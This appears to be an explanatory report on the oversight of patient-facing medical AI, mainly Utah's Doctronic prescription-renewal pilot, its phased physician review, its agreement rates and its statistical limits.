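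None of the 100 chats was stopped, but the true rate of stops could still be as high as about 3%. The clinic also made the study safer by excluding patients who needed emergency care, were pregnant or had come about their mental health. Patients needed a computer or other non-phone device, and participants tended to be younger than the clinic's usual urgent patients.

Eight weeks later, the researchers checked the records of the 98 patients who had kept their appointments. AMIE's list of possible diagnoses had included the final diagnosis for 88 of them, and its first suggestion had matched it for 55. These figures may somewhat overstate AMIE's accuracy, because clinicians could see its list before making their own diagnoses, and no test had confirmed the final diagnosis for 52 patients. Evaluators who did not know who had written each treatment plan rated AMIE's plans about as safe and appropriate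 as the clinicians' plans, but less practical and less cost-effective.

AMIE did well at getting information from patients, which is where the Oxford conversations first failed. It led the conversation, so patients did not have to know which symptoms mattered. The study did not test whether patients could have chosen the right care by themselves, because they all had an appointment. A physician who watches every chat saves no time, so a clinic could not keep this up for thousands of patients.

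### Is imperfect advice better than none?

The FDA has asked whether AI functions for patients need stricter controls. People with no other source of advice could lose the most from such controls, but a chatbot doesn't necessarily help them. In the Oxford study, the control group had no chatbot or doctor and chose the right level of care about as often as the chatbot users did. Although the study tested 2024 models, it shows that makers should have to demonstrate that their chatbots improve on internet search, which most people with access to a chatbot also have.

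Even wrong advice can leave some users better off. Advice to see a doctor within two days could help an asthma patient who would otherwise have stayed home for a week, but harm one who was about to leave for the hospital.

Suppose 100 users have an emergency, and a chatbot tells 80 of them to go to hospital. If everyone follows the advice and its errors are unrelated to the users' own judgment, the effects are:

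| Would have gone to hospital anyway | Helped by the chatbot | Kept away by the chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| 50 of 100 | 40 | 10 |
| 90 of 100 | 8 | 18 |

The chatbot has the same error rate in both groups, but it does more good than harm in the first, even if harm counts double, and more harm than good in the second. The benefit in the first group would be smaller if the chatbot and the users tended to miss the same emergencies, such as asthma attacks that worsen slowly.

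A general chatbot serves both groups, but it could ask what the user plans to do and then avoid talking anyone out of seeking urgent care, except perhaps where tests had shown its reassurance to be very reliable. This would prevent much of the harm to the second group without taking help away from the first. More people would go to hospital needlessly, so the rule would work best where a hospital is easy to reach.

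Stricter standards are therefore easiest to justify for advice to wait or stay at home. Makers should have to show that such advice is rarely wrong, both in textbook emergencies and in the slowly developing ones that ChatGPT Health handled badly. Lighter rules make sense for uses such as summarising test results or preparing questions for an appointment, which *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short*, from the American Academy of Family Physicians, describes as suitable for these tools. A mistake in these uses can still mislead a patient, but a doctor has a chance to correct it.

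Whichever rules apply, makers should test their products with members of the public. This need not be expensive or slow. The Oxford researchers paid participants £2.25 each, less than £3,000 in total, and collected all the responses in under eight weeks.

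## When may AI act on a patient without a clinician's approval?

When software sends a prescription to a pharmacy, a mistake takes effect unless somebody steps in, whereas a chatbot's bad advice does harm only if somebody follows it. Regulators already let software diagnose eye disease and screen for tuberculosis without a specialist, but a person still decides on the treatment. In January 2026, Utah began a pilot that could eventually let AI renew prescriptions without a doctor's approval.

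### Where case-by-case approval ends

*From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action* (Liu and Liu, 2026) proposes five levels of autonomy for clinical AI. The table illustrates them with invented examples involving a blood pressure drug.

| Level | Name | What the software does |
|---|---|---|
| A0 | Informational support | Shows the doctor the guideline for the drug |
| A1 | Advisory decision support | Recommends a renewal, which the doctor then writes |
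| A2 | Human-confirmed execution | Prepares the renewal and sends it once the doctor approves |
| A3 | Bounded delegated action | Sends the renewal itself, within fixed limits |
| A4 | Adaptive autonomous management | Adjusts the treatment over months as the patient's blood pressure changes |

Liu and Liu call the step from A2 to A3 the delegation boundary. At A2, a clinician must understand and approve each action for each patient before the software takes it. At A3, the software acts within limits that people set in advance, and nobody approves the individual case. A clinic has therefore crossed the boundary if its doctors check every AI prescription the morning after it is issued.

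A level applies to one task in one workflow, so a single product could renew prescriptions at A3 and suggest dose changes at A1. A system's skill doesn't determine its level. *A six-level clinical autonomy framework for artificial intelligence in dentistry* points out that a very capable system has little authority if a clinician must approve what it does. *Medical AI Agents for Clinical Decision Support* describes this as current practice, in which agents gather information and prepare work while people make the final decision.

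The boundary between A2 and A3 is less clear in practice. A doctor who approves 60 renewals in ten minutes is formally working at A2, but the result for the patient may be much the same as at A3. Liu and Liu therefore propose controls to check whether human review is effective. They also treat greater autonomy as optional, so a hospital may have good reason never to go beyond A2.

### How the Utah pilot works

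Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can temporarily waive state rules for companies that want to test AI. Its partner in this pilot is Doctronic, which runs a free health chatbot and sells video visits with doctors. The Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that state and federal laws technically don't allow AI programs to handle prescriptions, but that Utah waived the requirements and the FDA has signalled it doesn't plan to intervene.

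The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025, allows Doctronic's AI to renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days if a licensed clinician has already prescribed the drug. The AI may not start a new drug, change a treatment plan or handle controlled substances. The original list of drugs it could renew had about 190 entries, mostly for common conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes, depression and asthma. The list left out injections and short courses of antibiotics but included blood thinners and a drug for irregular heart rhythms.

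A renewal goes through these steps:

1. The patient opens an account and proves their identity.
2. The patient photographs the pill bottle or an old label. The software reads the drug and dose, and checks that the name matches.
3. The software looks up the patient's prescription history on Surescripts, an electronic prescription network. If it finds a newer prescription with a different dose, the case goes to a physician.
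4. The AI asks whether the drug is working and about side effects, other medicines, allergies, new illnesses and overdue laboratory tests.
5. The AI either approves the renewal or passes the case to a physician, for example because the answers conflict or the case is complicated.

Patients can ask for a physician at any point. Pharmacists can see that a renewal came from AI and can refer it to one of Doctronic's physicians if they are concerned.

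Physician review decreases over three phases. The last column applies Liu and Liu's scale.

| Phase | Patients | What physicians review | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 | Every decision, before the pharmacy receives it | A2 |
| 2 | Next 1,000 | Every decision, afterwards | A3 |
| 3 | All later patients | 5–10% of renewals each month | A3 |

The AI therefore first acts without a clinician's prior approval at the start of phase two. A physician who finds a mistake at that stage can still phone the patient, which may be soon enough for an allergy pill but not for a blood thinner if the patient is already bleeding. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports a second phase with less oversight, in which the company would check only 10% of cases.

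### Why the agreement rate is both 91% and 97%

In May 2026, the state published results for the first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and passed the other 28% to a physician. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, which quotes the state's data sheet, reports that physicians agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals. When the first physician wanted more information before approving a renewal, a second physician reviewed the case. At least one physician found the renewal appropriate in 97% of cases, which is the other figure people cite from these results.

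For every 1,000 requests, these percentages work out roughly as follows:

| AI's decision | Physicians' view | Requests |
|---|---|---|
| Renew | First physician agreed | 655 |
| Renew | First physician wanted more information, second agreed with the AI | 43 |
| Renew | Neither physician agreed | 22 |
| Pass to a physician | Appropriate | 193 |
| Pass to a physician | Overly cautious | 87 |

The 91% agreement rate is the fairer measure because second physicians saw only the disputed renewals, so their reviews could raise the rate but not lower it. They sided with the AI in about two-thirds of the disputes. If doctors differ that much, a second physician might also have objected to some of the 655 renewals that nobody reviewed again.

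Doctronic's own physicians did the rating, although the state has started an independent review. The physicians judged whether a renewal was appropriate based on the information the AI had gathered. If the AI never asked about a recent fall, the physician might approve a blood thinner for the same reason the AI did, so a high agreement rate does not show that the AI asked the necessary questions.

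After about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page reported no serious safety incidents. Doctronic rated the risk no higher than "minor-to-moderate" in any case where its AI and physicians disagreed. An outside team tried to trick the system and found vulnerabilities, which the office thought were unlikely to harm ordinary users. The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefit because it had scheduled most measurements of benefit for later phases.

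Seven months after launch, the pilot was still in phase one, in which a physician had to approve every renewal by the AI. The results therefore can't show how patients would fare without that approval, or whether the company's physicians would notice less once they saw only a sample of renewals.

### What 250 patients can rule out

Suppose phase one ends with 250 renewals, one per patient, and no serious errors. If the true rate of serious errors is r, the chance of seeing none is (1 − r)²⁵⁰. That chance falls to 5% when r is about 12 per 1,000, so the result rules out, with 95% confidence, only rates higher than that.

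| Renewals reviewed, with no serious errors | Highest error rate still compatible | Chance of missing a rate of 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 12 per 1,000 | 78% |
| 1,250 | 2.4 per 1,000 | 29% |
| 3,000 | 1 per 1,000 | 5% |

At 100,000 renewals a year, a rate of 12 per 1,000 would mean 1,200 serious errors. Completing phase two as the agreement describes would lower that upper limit to 240 errors. If physicians checked only 10% of the renewals in phase two, the two phases together would include 350 checked renewals, and the limit would be about 850 errors.

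The sample is better for finding common faults. A mistake that affects one patient in 50 would almost certainly appear at least once among 250. Phase one can therefore rule out plainly unfit software before anyone relaxes the supervision.

The calculation also assumes that physicians recognise every serious error they see. If they catch only half, the limit after 250 patients rises to about 2.4%. The limit also applies to all the drugs combined, not to each one. If 20 of the 250 patients took blood thinners, finding no serious errors among those 20 would be compatible with a serious error rate of up to 14% for that group.

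Under the signed agreement, the first phase covers 250 patients in total, or little more than one patient per drug on the list. Some accounts instead describe 250 renewals in each class of drug, which would be a much stronger test because the 1.2% limit would then apply to blood thinners and antidepressants separately.

### What the licensing board and other critics object to

In April 2026, members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called on the state to suspend the pilot immediately. They had learned of it only after it went live. Their medical objection was that a renewal is a clinical decision, in which someone has to check for side effects and new drug interactions and judge whether the drug still works. A patient who keeps renewing without that check may stay on the wrong treatment for years.

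The state refused the next day, and the board couldn't stop the pilot because its role is advisory. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) notes that physicians were still approving every renewal and that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch. That reply is adequate for phase one, but the board's objection mostly concerns the later phases.

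The two sides also compare the AI with different things. The board compares it with a doctor who reassesses the patient. In a May memo, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) argued that ordinary renewals often don't involve such a reassessment. A covering clinician may work through a queue of requests with little individual review, and Utah pharmacists can already give an emergency refill without the prescriber's authorisation. But the office conceded that missing information matters most in long-term illness. A Surescripts record shows which drugs a patient has collected, but not whether their kidneys have got worse since the last prescription.

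The office considered requiring Doctronic to either obtain the patient's health record or hold a free video appointment before the AI could renew a prescription. It recommended a weaker rule, which requires the company to suggest both but lets patients decline. One reason was that about 22% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider and so may have no record to retrieve. This isn't a strong argument against the stricter rule, because those patients could still have used the service after one free video call, and the rule would mainly have excluded people who refused the call.

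The same memo gives the critics some support on the choice of drugs. Experts had reviewed the list before launch, and the office claimed that it already excluded drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. Yet the memo proposed new safeguards for several drugs on it:

- Doctronic should remove flecainide, the heart rhythm drug, from the list.
- Before renewing the blood thinners apixaban, rivaroxaban or clopidogrel, the AI should ask about bleeding, planned procedures and other medicines that raise the risk. Patients should see a physician at about 90 days and twice a year after that, with current laboratory results on file.
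- The AI should never renew short, tapering courses of steroids. Patients on long-term prednisone should see a physician at 60 days and then every three months.
- Patients on the diuretic chlorthalidone should have a blood test within 30 days of the first refill and see a physician at 90 days.

These are sensible precautions, but it is worrying that the state identified them four months after the launch. Physician approval limited the danger in the meantime.

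Doctors' organisations and consumer advocates support the board's position. The American College of Physicians (2026), which represents internal medicine doctors, argues that agreement rates alone don't establish safety. It wants independent, peer-reviewed evidence on whether the AI misses important problems, wrongly approves or denies refills, or works worse for underserved groups. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer group, also disputes that renewals are low-risk paperwork.

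Supporters reply that people die when they don't take their medicines, and both the state and Doctronic cite an estimate of 125,000 such deaths a year in the United States. Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle attributes about 30% of the problem to difficulty in getting prescriptions, which includes being unable to afford the drug. Even if that share applied to deaths, a renewal tool could prevent only some of the roughly 37,500 deaths a year, because it can't make a drug cheaper or persuade someone to take it. That could still be a large benefit, but the pilot would have to measure it, ideally by comparing what share of similar patients keep taking their drugs with and without the service.

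### How much autonomy should AI be able to earn?

Staged approval like Utah's has spread quickly. In Britain, the National Commission recommended it for medical AI. A product would start under tight limits and gain more freedom as evidence from its use accumulated. The government accepted the Commission's recommendations in October 2026.

The FDA's August discussion paper on generative AI raises the possibility of competency-based evaluation. Evaluators would test a defined set of skills, much as examiners do with doctors, instead of sampling everything a language model might be asked. This would help a regulator decide whether a product is ready for the first stage of authorisation. Staged authorisation covers what happens afterwards, so a regulator could use both.

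The American medical profession is more reluctant. Taken literally, the AMA's June 2026 policies would never let AI go beyond A2. The American College of Physicians would allow autonomous renewals, but only after independent evidence that they are safe, effective and fair. According to the Utah Medical Board's *Meeting Minutes* (2026), a representative of the Federation of State Medical Boards said in June that its guidance treats AI as a tool to assist clinicians and doesn't cover autonomous use. The federation, whose members license American doctors, hopes to develop guidelines that would help Utah and other states. Utah therefore had to write its own standard without a professional one to follow.

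Liu and Liu are more specific about what a hospital should write down. An "automation scope of practice" would record what the software may do and under what conditions. An "autonomy safety case" would link that permission to evidence from the place where the software is used and state the remaining risks. A safety case for Utah would have to explain why physicians' agreement with the AI on 250 patients justifies removing prior approval for each drug on the list. Utah's formal agreement names the measures to track, such as how often physicians agree with the AI, but sets no numerical threshold the AI must meet to enter the next phase.

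An absolute ban on A3 seems too strict for tasks like renewing an allergy pill, where mistakes are usually minor and a pharmacist still sees the prescription. The College's demand for independent evidence is more reasonable, and meeting it would cost less for a short list of low-risk drugs than for 190 drugs at once.

### Is this like training a doctor?

Staged autonomy resembles medical training, in which doctors start under supervision and gain independence as they show competence. Eric Bressman, a doctor at the University of Pennsylvania, has called for a licensing framework for AI on similar grounds. The analogy supports close supervision at the start but is a less reliable guide to when supervision can end.

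A supervisor who watches a junior doctor manage 20 patients with high blood pressure learns something about how that doctor will handle a different illness, because the doctor will draw on the same training and usually knows when to ask for help. Software's performance can vary much more from one illness to another. In the triage study described earlier, ChatGPT Health recognised every stroke but usually underestimated a worsening asthma attack, so it would have passed a test that covered only strokes.

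An AI's success with one set of drugs is therefore weak evidence that it will succeed with another. The Utah Department of Commerce describes a second pilot, run by the company Legion, that adapts the limits to mental health. The AI can't renew antipsychotics or benzodiazepines, and it must pass the patient to a clinician if it detects suicidal thoughts, pregnancy or signs of mania. As in the first pilot, a physician checks the first 250 requests.

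In October 2026 Utah added three more pilots. *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026) reports that they cover refills, first prescriptions for acne, and care plans for pelvic floor therapy. *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that all three could eventually operate without human review. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) names Intermountain and University of Utah Health among the organisations that have signed on.

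A first prescription is a different task from a renewal, where a clinician has already made the diagnosis and chosen the drug, and the patient has taken it. To write a first prescription for acne, the AI has to make sure that the rash is acne and that the drug is safe for this patient, who may be pregnant. Doctronic's results provide almost no evidence about either skill, so the new pilots need their own evidence.

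The analogy is also weak for updates, because a company can replace a model overnight for every patient, while doctors change gradually. Doctronic's other co-founder, Adam Oskowitz, has said the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals, since physicians judged 31% of the cases passed to them overly cautious. Suppose a change let the AI approve half of the 87 unnecessary referrals in the earlier table, but also a tenth of the 193 appropriate ones. About 44 more patients per 1,000 would get a quick renewal, and 19 would get a renewal that a physician should have reviewed. Agreement rates measured before the change wouldn't reveal those 19 cases.

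The agreement does not require an updated system to return to phase one. Mello (2026) analysed the pilot in a medical journal article, *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals*. TechTarget reports that Mello warns of "scope creep", in which a vendor significantly changes an accepted tool with less scrutiny than the tool first received.

One advantage of software over a doctor here is that it can be retested after every change. The agreement requires Doctronic to log each decision, so the company could run past cases through the new version and have physicians review every case where the decision changed. This would work less well for the patient interview, since a new version may ask questions that earlier patients never answered. Briefly requiring a clinician's prior approval again after a major update, perhaps for the first few hundred patients, would cover the interview.

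### Who is liable, and when should closer supervision return?

Under the Utah agreement, an injured patient keeps every legal remedy against Doctronic, and the company must protect the state from claims arising from its work. But the state's licensing division won't discipline a clinician just for being the named prescriber on a renewal the AI authorised. That is fair if the clinician never saw the case, but it means the patient's main protection is a claim against the company.

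Doctronic's terms of service appeared to make such a claim difficult. They said the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. In its May memo, the state's AI office proposed removing the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for renewals under the pilot. Mello had already criticised the contract as unclear about the company's accountability for prescribing errors. The case for holding the company responsible is stronger at A3 than at A2, because at A3 no clinician has a chance to stop the prescription. The maker of IDx-DR has accepted liability on similar terms, and a state could require companies to do the same before entering phase two.

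The state can change or cancel the pilot if the AI fails to meet safety benchmarks, and either side can end the agreement at any time. But without numerical limits, officials would have to decide what counts as failure after a problem had appeared, when the company and its patients already depended on the service.

Sampling also delays the discovery of problems. Suppose the AI renews 10,000 prescriptions a month in phase three and makes 10 serious errors. If physicians review a random 5% of renewals, they have about a 40% chance of seeing at least one of those errors that month. If they review 10%, the chance is about 65%. With a 5% sample, about 20 serious errors would occur for each one that reached a reviewer, who might still miss it.

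The state therefore needs triggers that don't depend on the random sample. It could suspend renewals of a drug after a single report of serious harm by a patient or pharmacist, and check recent cases when the approval rate rises suddenly. Physicians could also review a larger share of renewals for blood thinners than for allergy pills. Liu and Liu similarly propose that a hospital withhold, downgrade or suspend an action when the conditions that justified it no longer hold.

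A company can return to full review only if enough physicians are available. Reviewing 10,000 renewals a month at three minutes each would take 500 hours, roughly the working time of three full-time doctors. A company that no longer employs those doctors would have to stop most renewals until it hired replacements, and patients who relied on the service could run out of medicine.
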